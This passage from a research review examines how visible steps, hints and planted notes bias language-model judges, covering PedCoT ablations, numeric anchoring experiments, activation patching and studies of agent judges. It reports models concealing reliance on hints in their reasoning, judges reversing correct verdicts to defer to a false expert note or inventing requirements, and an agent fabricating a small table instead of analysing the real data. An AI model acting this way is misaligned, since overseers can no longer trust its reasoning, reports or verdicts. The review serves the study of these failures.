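| GPT-4 Turbo, BIG-Bench Mistake | 69 | 16 |
| GPT-4, PRM800K | 35 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, PRM800K | 40 | 27 |

If the arithmetic subset has the same mix as the full set, a judge that approved everything would score about 16. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16 even with the step hidden as before, so hiding the step is not sufficient by itself.

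This result follows partly from PedCoT's rule for failing a step. An arithmetic solution with a slip usually has the right concepts and approach, so only the calculation comparison can produce a contradiction. Without that comparison, PedCoT has almost no way to fail the step, however good the model is at spotting the slip.

The instruction also tells the model to list every expression in the question and earlier steps that is not yet fully computed, and then to "carefully calculate" the results. The model can end up working out much of the remaining problem, not just the next step. In the second request, it can then compare those numbers with the target step. But a model could do the same calculations with the step in view, and the strong arithmetic results of one-stage PedCoT suggest that GPT-4 often did.

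An appendix reports that GPT-3.5, using PedCoT, caught 229 flawed arithmetic solutions and 176 flawed competition solutions, the same numbers as GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was worse at accepting sound solutions and at locating mistakes. The matching counts may be a coincidence, but they would make sense if PedCoT's strict rule for failing a solution accounted for many of the catches.

### Evidence from newer models

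Nobody seems to have published a replication of the one-stage test, or of SelfCheck's comparison, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied six recent open-weight models that answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. In its method, MirageCheck, the model produces a rival answer, writes a question that would distinguish it from the original, and answers that question from the image with both answers hidden. In a final request, the model decides which answer the observation supports.

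Jin and colleagues then showed the two answers during the observation request and kept everything else fixed, including the number of requests. The PedCoT test lacks this kind of control. The rate at which the models accepted wrong answers rose from 52.8% to 55.8% (the 95% interval for the increase is 0.6 to 5.6 points). Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

So hiding had a small effect of its own. The effect may be larger for a mathematical step, because Jin and colleagues showed two competing answers without indicating which one the model had proposed, and that is a weaker anchor than a single step presented as the solver's work. Their task also involved reading images, which is quite different from doing algebra.

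They also checked whether extra requests could explain MirageCheck's results. In the cases where every method gave a verdict, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck, which also uses about nine requests, accepted 55.8%. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but this comparison doesn't test whether dividing the check into easier parts does.

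When the models solved the problem again with the proposed answer hidden, they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the data set, compared with 68% to 76% for an ordinary check. Jin and colleagues examined 1,503 wrong answers and found that the second attempt repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, about 76% of the time and was right only 8% of the time. The models did better than with an ordinary check when they wrote down what they saw in the image before seeing the proposed answer, accepting 56% to 62% of wrong answers. What the model does while the answer is hidden seems to matter more than the hiding, much as in the PedCoT ablation.

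Some evidence suggests that order also matters for a current text model. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave one frontier model incorrect claims from another AI system and restricted its ability to verify them. The model adopted the incorrect claim in 54.2% of trials when it saw the claim first, and in 31.6% when it had already committed to its own answer. These conditions resemble one-stage and two-stage prompting, but the model was answering questions rather than checking steps, and the prompts also differed in length. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's tool use failed.

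The one-stage test may measure something different on current models. GPT-4 began its visible answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, where it can solve the problem independently within a single request. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that such models often solve the problem themselves when asked to grade a solution, but still give full marks to many solutions with flawed reasoning and a correct final answer. GPT-5 noticed the flaws in only 51.6% of these solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models tested, in 83.4%. Often the model had worked out the right answer, found it at the end of the solution, and accepted the flawed steps before it.

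## Why would a visible step pull the judgement?

Models such as GPT-5 sometimes work out the right answer and still approve the flawed steps that lead to it, so lack of skill can't explain every missed error. A visible step could change the verdict because the model copies it, treats it as evidence, or has been trained to be agreeable. The step may also have no effect, and the model would have made the same mistake without seeing it. These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can in principle separate them.

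### Four explanations and what they predict

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text so far. Suppose a one-stage prompt includes step 4 of the alphabetical-order solution, "credulity, phone, ponderosa", and the model has to write what the step should contain. The model starts with "credulity". The next word should be "hypochlorite", but "phone" comes next in the prompt's list, which makes the model more likely to write "phone". If it does, its analysis omits "hypochlorite" just as the step does, and comparing the two shows no difference.

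If this kind of copying is the cause, the error in the analysis should match the error in the step. If step 4 omitted ponderosa instead of hypochlorite, the analysis should omit ponderosa too. Copying should also occur in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

A visible step is also evidence of the right answer, because most steps are right. Suppose that 95% of a solver's steps are correct, and that a judge working out each step itself is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the solver's. If the two never make the same mistake, then out of 1,000 steps the judge's version would differ from 190 correct ones and all 50 wrong ones. The solver's step would therefore be right in 79% of disagreements, so a judge scored only on how often it is right would do best by siding with the step every time.

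Such a judge would approve all 1,000 steps, so it would be right 95% of the time but useless as a check, because it would miss all 50 errors. If it instead reported each step it disagreed with, it would raise 190 false alarms, but the steps it flagged would have a 21% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for steps overall. The person asking for a check usually wants that independent signal, since they can work out for themselves that most steps are right.

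If the model treats the step as evidence, its judgement should shift further toward the step when it is unsure of its own answer, and less when the prompt describes the solver as unreliable. A randomly generated number shouldn't shift its judgement at all.

Companies also train assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and people may rate agreement more highly than criticism. This could make a model tend to approve whatever it is shown. In that case, base models, which lack this training, should show little pull, and the pull in trained models should depend on what the user seems to want. A trained model should find more faults in a step if the user seems to hope it is wrong, whereas copying would favor the step's content whatever the user wanted.

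Finally, the judge may have the same weakness as the solver. It would then make the same mistake whether or not it saw the step, so this isn't anchoring, and using a different model as the judge should help more than hiding the step. The repeated errors in Jin and colleagues' medical-image experiments are some evidence for this. But a shared weakness can't explain why GPT-4 accepted more flawed solutions with one-stage PedCoT than with two-stage PedCoT, because the same model judged the same solutions both times.

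### Do irrelevant numbers have a pull too?

Most of what researchers know about how anchoring works in language models comes from experiments with numbers, similar to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. The three main studies don't ask a model to check a line of reasoning, so applying their results to steps in a solution is an inference. Unlike a number, which can pull an estimate up or down, a step has several parts and may be wrong in many ways.

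*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of question. In 60, the model first had to say whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimate it. In the other 40, the prompt contained an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine, before asking for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each condition for most models, and counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was statistically significant and fairly large.

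| Model | Anchored by a "higher or lower" question | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The two columns use different thresholds, so comparing models within a column is safer. Irrelevant numbers affected the larger models far less than the tiny ones, but "higher or lower" questions still anchored about a third of the answers. That could be partly reasonable, since someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure. A solver's step carries much more information, so a strong model could ignore an irrelevant number from a slot machine and still shift its judgement toward the step.

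Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, and put a sentence about a slot machine that included a number before each question. Control prompts had a string of Xs instead of the number. The shifts below are fractions of the range of options, so −0.112 means the model's average answer moved down by 11.2% of that range.

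| Model | Shift with a low number | Shift with a high number | Questions where both numbers pulled as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | 58% |

Both base models anchored, so training on approval isn't necessary for the effect. Instruction tuning made the average shift larger in three of the four comparisons, but less consistent from question to question. Instruction tuning also involves more than human ratings, so even a clear increase wouldn't show that training on approval caused it.

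In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo found the same general pattern in six small open models, including GPT-2, which learned only to predict text. Changing the number in the prompt from 10 to 65 raised their estimates by a median of about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The questions differed, so these figures don't show that people anchor three times as much as these models.

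Sycophancy and anchoring may change in opposite directions as models get larger. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models were more sycophantic. Among the models Huang and colleagues tested, the larger ones anchored less. These studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast would be a little surprising if approval training caused both effects.

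In ordinary text, a number that comes just before a question is usually relevant to it. A model that learns to predict such text will learn to use nearby numbers, and may continue to do so when they are irrelevant. So even if a random number from a slot machine shifts the model's answer, that does not rule out the evidence explanation. Copying and using evidence may be partly the same process. The practical difference is whether the model can discount the number, or the step, when it has good reason to.

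Confidence also seems to matter. In Owusu and colleagues' summary of *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A reasoner weighing evidence would behave this way, but so would a much cruder process, since a small push from the anchor changes the outcome only when two answers are nearly tied.

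*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that when a model's initial belief about a question was weak, its written reasoning was more often unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresented how the model reached its answer. If the same holds for checking, hiding the step should help most when the judge is unsure what the step should be, but its independent analysis is also least likely to be right in those cases.

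### Tracing the pull inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward networks process the information at each position. The outputs of these parts are lists of numbers called activations. Activation patching tests whether a part matters by moving its activations from one run to another:

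1. Run the model on one prompt and save the part's activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in some respect and leads to a different answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the part's activations with the saved ones.

If the answer moves toward the one from the first run, the part carries some of the information that made the difference.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten questions on which the model had anchored. On the "higher or lower" questions, the activations at the anchor number affected the answer only in layers before the middle of the model, and not much more than those at the words naming the question's subject. The model's own earlier reply of "higher" or "lower" had almost no effect, which suggests that the anchoring wasn't just a result of keeping the answer consistent with that reply.

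They conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and that later reasoning can dilute it. But ten questions and one model are weak evidence, and the early effect has another possible explanation. Attention heads copy information from the anchor's position to later positions. After that, changing the activations at the anchor's own position will make little difference, even if the number still influences the answer through the later positions.

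Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, which is slow for a model with a very large number of connections between its parts. Attribution patching is a quicker approximation. It takes the difference in an activation between two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly:

estimated effect ≈ (activation with prompt A − activation with prompt B) × gradient

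For example, if an activation differs by 2 between the two prompts and the output falls by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.6. This assumes the rate is constant over that difference, which it often isn't. A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the prompts.

Owusu and colleagues applied attribution patching to the correct option's lead, which is its score minus that of the option matching the anchor. An irrelevant number reduced this lead on average in all four models. To test a set of connections, they kept its activations from the control run, replaced all others with activations from the anchored run, and measured how much of the lead returned. They repeated this with sets of different sizes and combined the results into an overall score with a maximum of 1.

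With the more careful method, sets of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while sets of individual parts scored only 0.60 to 0.71. The number's influence therefore seems to run along particular paths through the model, and there may be no single part responsible for anchoring that could be switched off. About two thirds of the most important connections for low numbers were also among the most important for high ones, and a set chosen for one worked almost as well for the other. Both results are consistent with the model having a general route for using a number from earlier in the text.

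The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models, so the "shallow" result from one Llama model doesn't seem to hold for every model family. Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. Owusu and colleagues took the top 5% of connections from the tuned Qwen model and tested them in the base model with low numbers. Those connections recovered 29% of the lost lead, compared with 92% for the base model's own top 5%. Tuning thus appears to reroute an effect that the base model already had.

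Valencia-Clavijo measured the influence of parts of the prompt, without looking inside the model. Each prompt had four parts, one of which was the anchor, so there were eight possible combinations of the other three. For each combination, he compared the model's log-probability for an answer with and without the anchor, then averaged the eight differences. (This average is called a Banzhaf value, and it was originally a way to measure voting power.)

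The results often didn't match the models' behaviour. For instance, GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates with the higher anchor, even though the anchor's measured contribution fell. I don't find this deeply puzzling.

The score averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, so it would rise if an anchor made every answer equally more likely, even though the estimate would not change. An anchor could also change the estimate without raising the score, by moving probability from low answers to high ones.

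### A checker that can do the sum but doesn't use it

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to checking a step. They gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short word problems that involved adding two single-digit numbers. Each prompt included a solution, and the model had to complete a statement about whether the solution was valid.

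When the solution gave "5 + 8 = 16" but a final answer of 13 apples, or had the correct equation but a final answer of 16, the models often detected the error. They did much worse when the solution had 16 in both places. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the weakest of the four models, fell from about 60% to 12%, mostly because it judged the wrong solutions valid. (To score, a model had to judge both a wrong solution and its corrected version correctly.) Yet all four models gave the right sum every time when they only had to complete the equation.

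Bertolazzi and colleagues used attribution patching to trace the verdicts to a small number of connections. Many of them involve what they call consistency heads, which are attention heads that respond when the digits in two places match. When 16 appeared in both places, the model tended to accept the solution. Replacing the activations of just six of these heads with activations from a prompt with mismatched numbers made the model much better at rejecting the consistent errors.

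The models did most of their checking in the middle layers, but the correct sum became readable only in the higher layers, so the check happened before the model had finished the calculation. Copying information from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1 improved its accuracy on the consistent errors by around 81% (apparently percentage points).

These models often accepted a wrong step just because its visible numbers agreed with each other. A shared weakness can't explain these failures, because the models could do the sums. They also weren't copying the error into a written analysis, since they wrote only a verdict.

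This suggests a benefit of two-stage prompting that has little to do with anchoring. If the model writes "13" in the first stage, the number becomes part of the text, and even the earliest layers can use it in the second stage. A one-stage prompt could have the same benefit if it got the model to write out the calculation without copying the 16. This inference is based on very small models and very easy sums, and a reasoning model may redo the sum in writing without being asked.

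### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reading the judge's analysis may not reveal anchoring. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes the experiments, they gave models prompts with features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning never mentioned the features. A one-stage analysis could likewise read like independent work even if the step had shaped it.

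Later work found the same problem in reasoning models, though not in every case. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes reasoning models that used a hint while denying they had seen one.

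Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. For each question, he picked one wrong answer at random and used it in every hint, changing only the suggestion's supposed source. Each text hint below therefore had 5,976 runs. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Supposed source of the wrong answer | Runs where the model switched to it | Reliance acknowledged |
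|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The key of an automated grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models switched about five times as often for the stolen answer key as for their own supposed earlier answer. If they only copied whatever the prompt contained, the source of the suggestion should hardly matter. The difference fits the evidence explanation fairly well, because an answer key is a better guide than one's own past guess. However, the hints were also worded differently, and the one about the stolen key told the model to use the information, so some of the difference may come from the model following that instruction.

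Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, that models were less overconfident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the user's instead of the model's. If a tendency to please the user were the main influence, the models should have been more overconfident in the user's answers. The pull of a step on a judge may therefore depend on whether the step appears to be the judge's own work, even if its content is identical.

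The acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the counting method. For the professor hint, Young's other method, which began with a search for phrases such as "professor said", gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making clear that the answer depended on him. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, so a user who saw only the judge's reply would usually not be able to tell what had influenced it.

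Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning one. Models can also give misleading reasoning when there is no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times, or "no" both times, at rates of up to 13%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. If a judge has a similar bias towards answering "correct", hiding the step won't remove it.

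Interrupting the analysis is a better test than reading it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer after the first sentence already matches the final one, the remaining reasoning probably didn't determine it. If a one-stage judge goes wrong by copying the step, its verdict should change around the point where the step's error enters the analysis. If the verdict is fixed from the start, the step must have affected it in some other way, or not at all.

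Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied wrong suggestions from users in a similar way. They generated over 200,000 alternative continuations of four models' reasoning to find sentences that committed a model to agreeing with the user. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations detected these sentences with 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. At least some of the agreement developed while these models were writing their reasoning, after they had read the suggestion.

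## Do current models still defer to what the prompt suggests?

Many of the models in these experiments were small or are now out of date. Three 2026 studies tested how larger or more recent models respond to suggestions in a prompt. The suggestions were the number of errors in a passage, the score from an earlier evaluation, and a reviewer's opinion of the work. All three kinds of suggestion could change a model's judgement considerably, although some models barely reacted.

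The three studies are only indirect evidence of how a visible step influences a judge, because they test cues (a count, a score or an opinion) rather than a step under review. A cue gives the model a conclusion to adopt, whereas a step gives it content that it may copy into its own analysis. A prompt can also leave out a cue, but the judge has to see the target step at some point.

### Telling a model how many errors to find

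Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. Each passage had four sentences and, by one annotator's count, between three and seven errors. The test, which Yang calls ErrorBench, has five prompts. They differ in what they tell the model about the errors:

- nothing,
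- that there are some,
- the true number,
- the true number plus two,
- the true number minus two.

The two false numbers are four apart, so a model that followed the prompt completely would report four more errors with the higher one.

| Model | Average miscount, no number given | Told two too many | Told two too few | Difference between the two false numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.0 | −1.7 | 3.74 |
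| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +2.0 | −1.3 | 3.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 | −1.6 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +1.9 | −1.7 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.6 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 | 0.14 |

The GPT and Claude models' error counts moved by 82% to 94% of the full four errors. Even an exaggerated number made GPT-5.4 report fewer errors. With no number in the prompt, it listed about seven too many, but when given a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that number for every passage. Telling the models only that there were some errors changed each model's average count by less than one.

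The Gemini models hardly reacted to the number, but this doesn't clearly show independence. They undercounted with every prompt and on average reported fewer errors than even the lower false number. When a follow-up also asked for a corrected version of the passage, both models left it out of 22 to 68 of 83 replies per prompt. Perhaps the limit on reply length cut their answers short, though Yang didn't test this.

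One passage shows how GPT-4o reached the number in the prompt. The annotator had marked four errors, including "theirselves". When given no number, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told there were six errors, it reported "theirselves" again and added five problems the annotator had not marked, four about spaces before punctuation marks and one about an article. It still missed the other three marked errors.

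Yang describes the four spaces as nonexistent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged similar spaces in a different passage when the prompt contained no number. Language datasets often put spaces between words and punctuation, so the text the models received may have contained those spaces. In that case, GPT-4o was padding its list with trivial faults more than inventing them.

The model is told in the prompt that the text contains exactly six errors and is asked to find them all, so if it lists six, it is partly just following instructions. Yang cautions that the experiment can't separate anchoring from following instructions or imitating the number. A prompt that attributed the number to an unreliable reader would be a better test of anchoring.

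A model that reports the right number of errors hasn't necessarily found the right ones. In the follow-up, which used 83 of the passages, stating the true number raised the score for counting by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. Even the false low number improved all six models' scores on a rougher measure of whether they had found the right places. This is probably because the measure penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, and a shorter list contains fewer false alarms.

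### Showing a judge an earlier score

Some automated systems score a text, revise it and score it again with a prompt that may still contain the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. The texts were competent but unexceptional summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, and they did not change during the experiment.

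The plain prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version added that the text was a revision. The full version also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, so it always implied a rejection. The table compares the full and plain versions.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
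|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight falls in score, all except Llama-3.1-8B's, are larger than the choice of texts would easily explain. The researchers collected 185,271 usable scores, but from only 20 texts, so the sizes of the falls are uncertain. Claude's could plausibly be from 0.25 to 1.14. The earlier score may not be the only cause of the falls, because the full prompt also added the attempt number.

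When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, showing it an earlier score raised the probability that its own score began with a 4 instead of a 5 from 7% to 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Under simple anchoring, a lower earlier score should pull the new one down further, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the fact of an earlier rejection, not to the number. On one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

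Some caution after a rejection is reasonable, because a text that has failed once is more likely than average to have something wrong with it. The researchers knew that the earlier score was random, but the judges had no access to that information. Even so, it may have been a mistake for the judges to count the rejection against a text they could evaluate directly.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a company's compliance system, which sorts messages into three classes. People had labelled the messages, and an older model had got 222 of them wrong. On those 222, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time with the plain prompt, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the older model's wrong label. For the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label of their own, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

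Every label given to GPT-4.1 in this test was wrong. In ordinary use, about half of the older model's labels would have been right, and some of those would presumably have helped, so the net damage would be smaller.

Adding an instruction to the prompt had mixed results. On the one summary where the researchers tried it, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with no added instruction, by 0.63 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis, and by 0.46 when it warned the judge to disregard earlier scores. But on the 219 compliance messages, there was no measurable loss of accuracy when the prompt included the same warning.

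### A reviewer's note against the judge's own evidence

A judge that can check the facts itself should have less reason to defer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that assess the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as moving files or repairing code. The judges could read everything the agent had done and use tools to run the code, query the database or look up a claim on the web.

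A judge first gave three verdicts on each of about 980 pieces of work, and the researchers took the majority. They then repeated the process with a note added to the prompt. In the note, they claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's majority verdict. Tests and other automatic checks established whether the work had actually succeeded.

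The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the note was added. The table pools the five sets of tasks, with percentages calculated from the reported counts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if every note is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
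| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with a false one. The study's headline figure of "up to 40%" seems to be Opus 4.7's average across all five sets, weighted equally. Results on individual sets ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, the latter based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the software repairs, which may have made it less likely to judge them wrong.

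Every judge changed wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. This roughly fits a judge that treats the note as evidence and is less likely to change a verdict it has strong reasons for. But wrong verdicts also tend to come from borderline cases, where any nudge could change the verdict.

Some verdicts would have changed without a note, because the same judge doesn't always reach the same verdict twice. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and Brown and colleagues don't report how often two sets of runs without a note disagree. The noise can't explain most of the result, but it makes the smaller effects hard to interpret. In one test, the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete. This note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note, and an unknown part of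 that 11% is noise.

#### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three kinds by comparing the judge's work with and without the note:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion, and then reverses it to agree with the note. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed this and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then failed the work with the words "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
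- **Hallucination:** the judge makes up a fact or a requirement to justify agreeing. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it for supposedly working in the wrong directory.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops looking once it finds something that fits the note. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming success, it never queried them and gave 95.

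Over-trust made up 67% of the harmful changes for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus (the paper gives its version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others). The two open-weight judges had a more even mix. Three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, assigned these labels by vote. To check the labels, three people sorted 97 of the changes and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models had labelled 26 of the 97 as hallucination, while the people labelled only 9, so the models may have understated over-trust.

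Over-trust is especially concerning for two-stage prompting, which relies on the model keeping a good independent analysis after it sees the step. These judges often had a good analysis and abandoned it. However, their prompts included an expert's confident verdict, while a step in a solution comes with no such endorsement.

The longer the Claude judges worked on a case, the more often the note overturned a correct verdict, while the open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. The correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23 for the Claude models), and the researchers didn't control how long a judge worked, so the Claude result may arise because difficult cases take longer and also leave more room for doubt.

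#### Which notes did the most damage

On four of the five sets of tasks, a note asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than a note asserting success.

| Tasks | Note asserts failure | Note asserts success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

A general tendency to approve can't explain the first four rows, because it would make the note asserting success the more effective one. Small faults are usually easy to find in a long piece of work, which may make a claim of failure easier to believe. Brown and colleagues suspect that the software repairs differ partly because the agent's work already included passing tests, which a judge can't easily dismiss.

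In step-checking, anchoring on a wrong step should lead a judge to approve bad work, but these notes had a larger effect in making judges reject good work. A prompt that hints at an error could therefore cause false alarms even if the judge never anchors on the step.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6 looked at failed work and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error it contained. It did this both with and without a note claiming that all of them were present. Of the kinds it left unmarked without the note, the percentages below show the share it marked with the note.

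- **Claim or request:** a note that asserted the errors raised 65%, but one that flagged them and asked the judge to verify them raised only 22%.
- **Source:** a domain expert's note raised 80%, an unattributed one 62%, and one from an earlier language-model judge 38%.
- **Confidence:** "definitely" raised 62% and "possibly" 22%.
- **Position:** the strongest note raised 77% in the judge's general instructions, but 43% when it appeared as a message in the agent's own record.

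The effect of the source is similar to what Young found with hints from professors and answer keys. The effect of position may be more relevant to checking a solution, because a target step is part of the material under review, not an instruction to the judge. If the same difference holds for steps, they should influence the judge less than these notes did.

#### Four attempts to protect the judge

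Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. One was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should rely on the evidence. Another was a checklist that required specific evidence for each requirement of the task. They also tried a page of general rules for judging, drawn from the judge's past mistakes, and a second pass, run without tools, that cancelled any "fail" verdict that didn't cite an observed failure.

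The last column of the table is a calculation for 300 correct and 100 wrong verdicts, which is close to Sonnet 4.6's actual ratio.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −24 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | −3 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −29 |
| General rules | 8% | 13% | −11 |
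| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −19 |

(The 18% in the first row is higher than Sonnet 4.6's 11% in the main results, probably because of a different way of averaging the five sets.)

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the warning also prevents useful corrections. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. One judge that had seen the note looked for an archived copy of a blocked web page and found that the agent's claim was false. They conclude that a judge should learn to weigh such notes rather than ignore them.

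That would be ideal, but the warning is the better choice for now. Correct verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so preventing harm mattered more than preserving corrections. The checklist left the judge slightly worse off than no remedy. Removing the note would by definition bring the net change to zero, which none of the four remedies did. Preserving corrections would matter more if most notes were right, and the warning might work less well against a kind of cue its writers hadn't anticipated.

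### Finding the first wrong step

Even a judge with no misleading cue in its prompt may be poor at finding errors. The best-known test of this for written mathematics is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. The model reads a solution and has to name the first wrong step, or report that there isn't one. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the score combines two accuracies:

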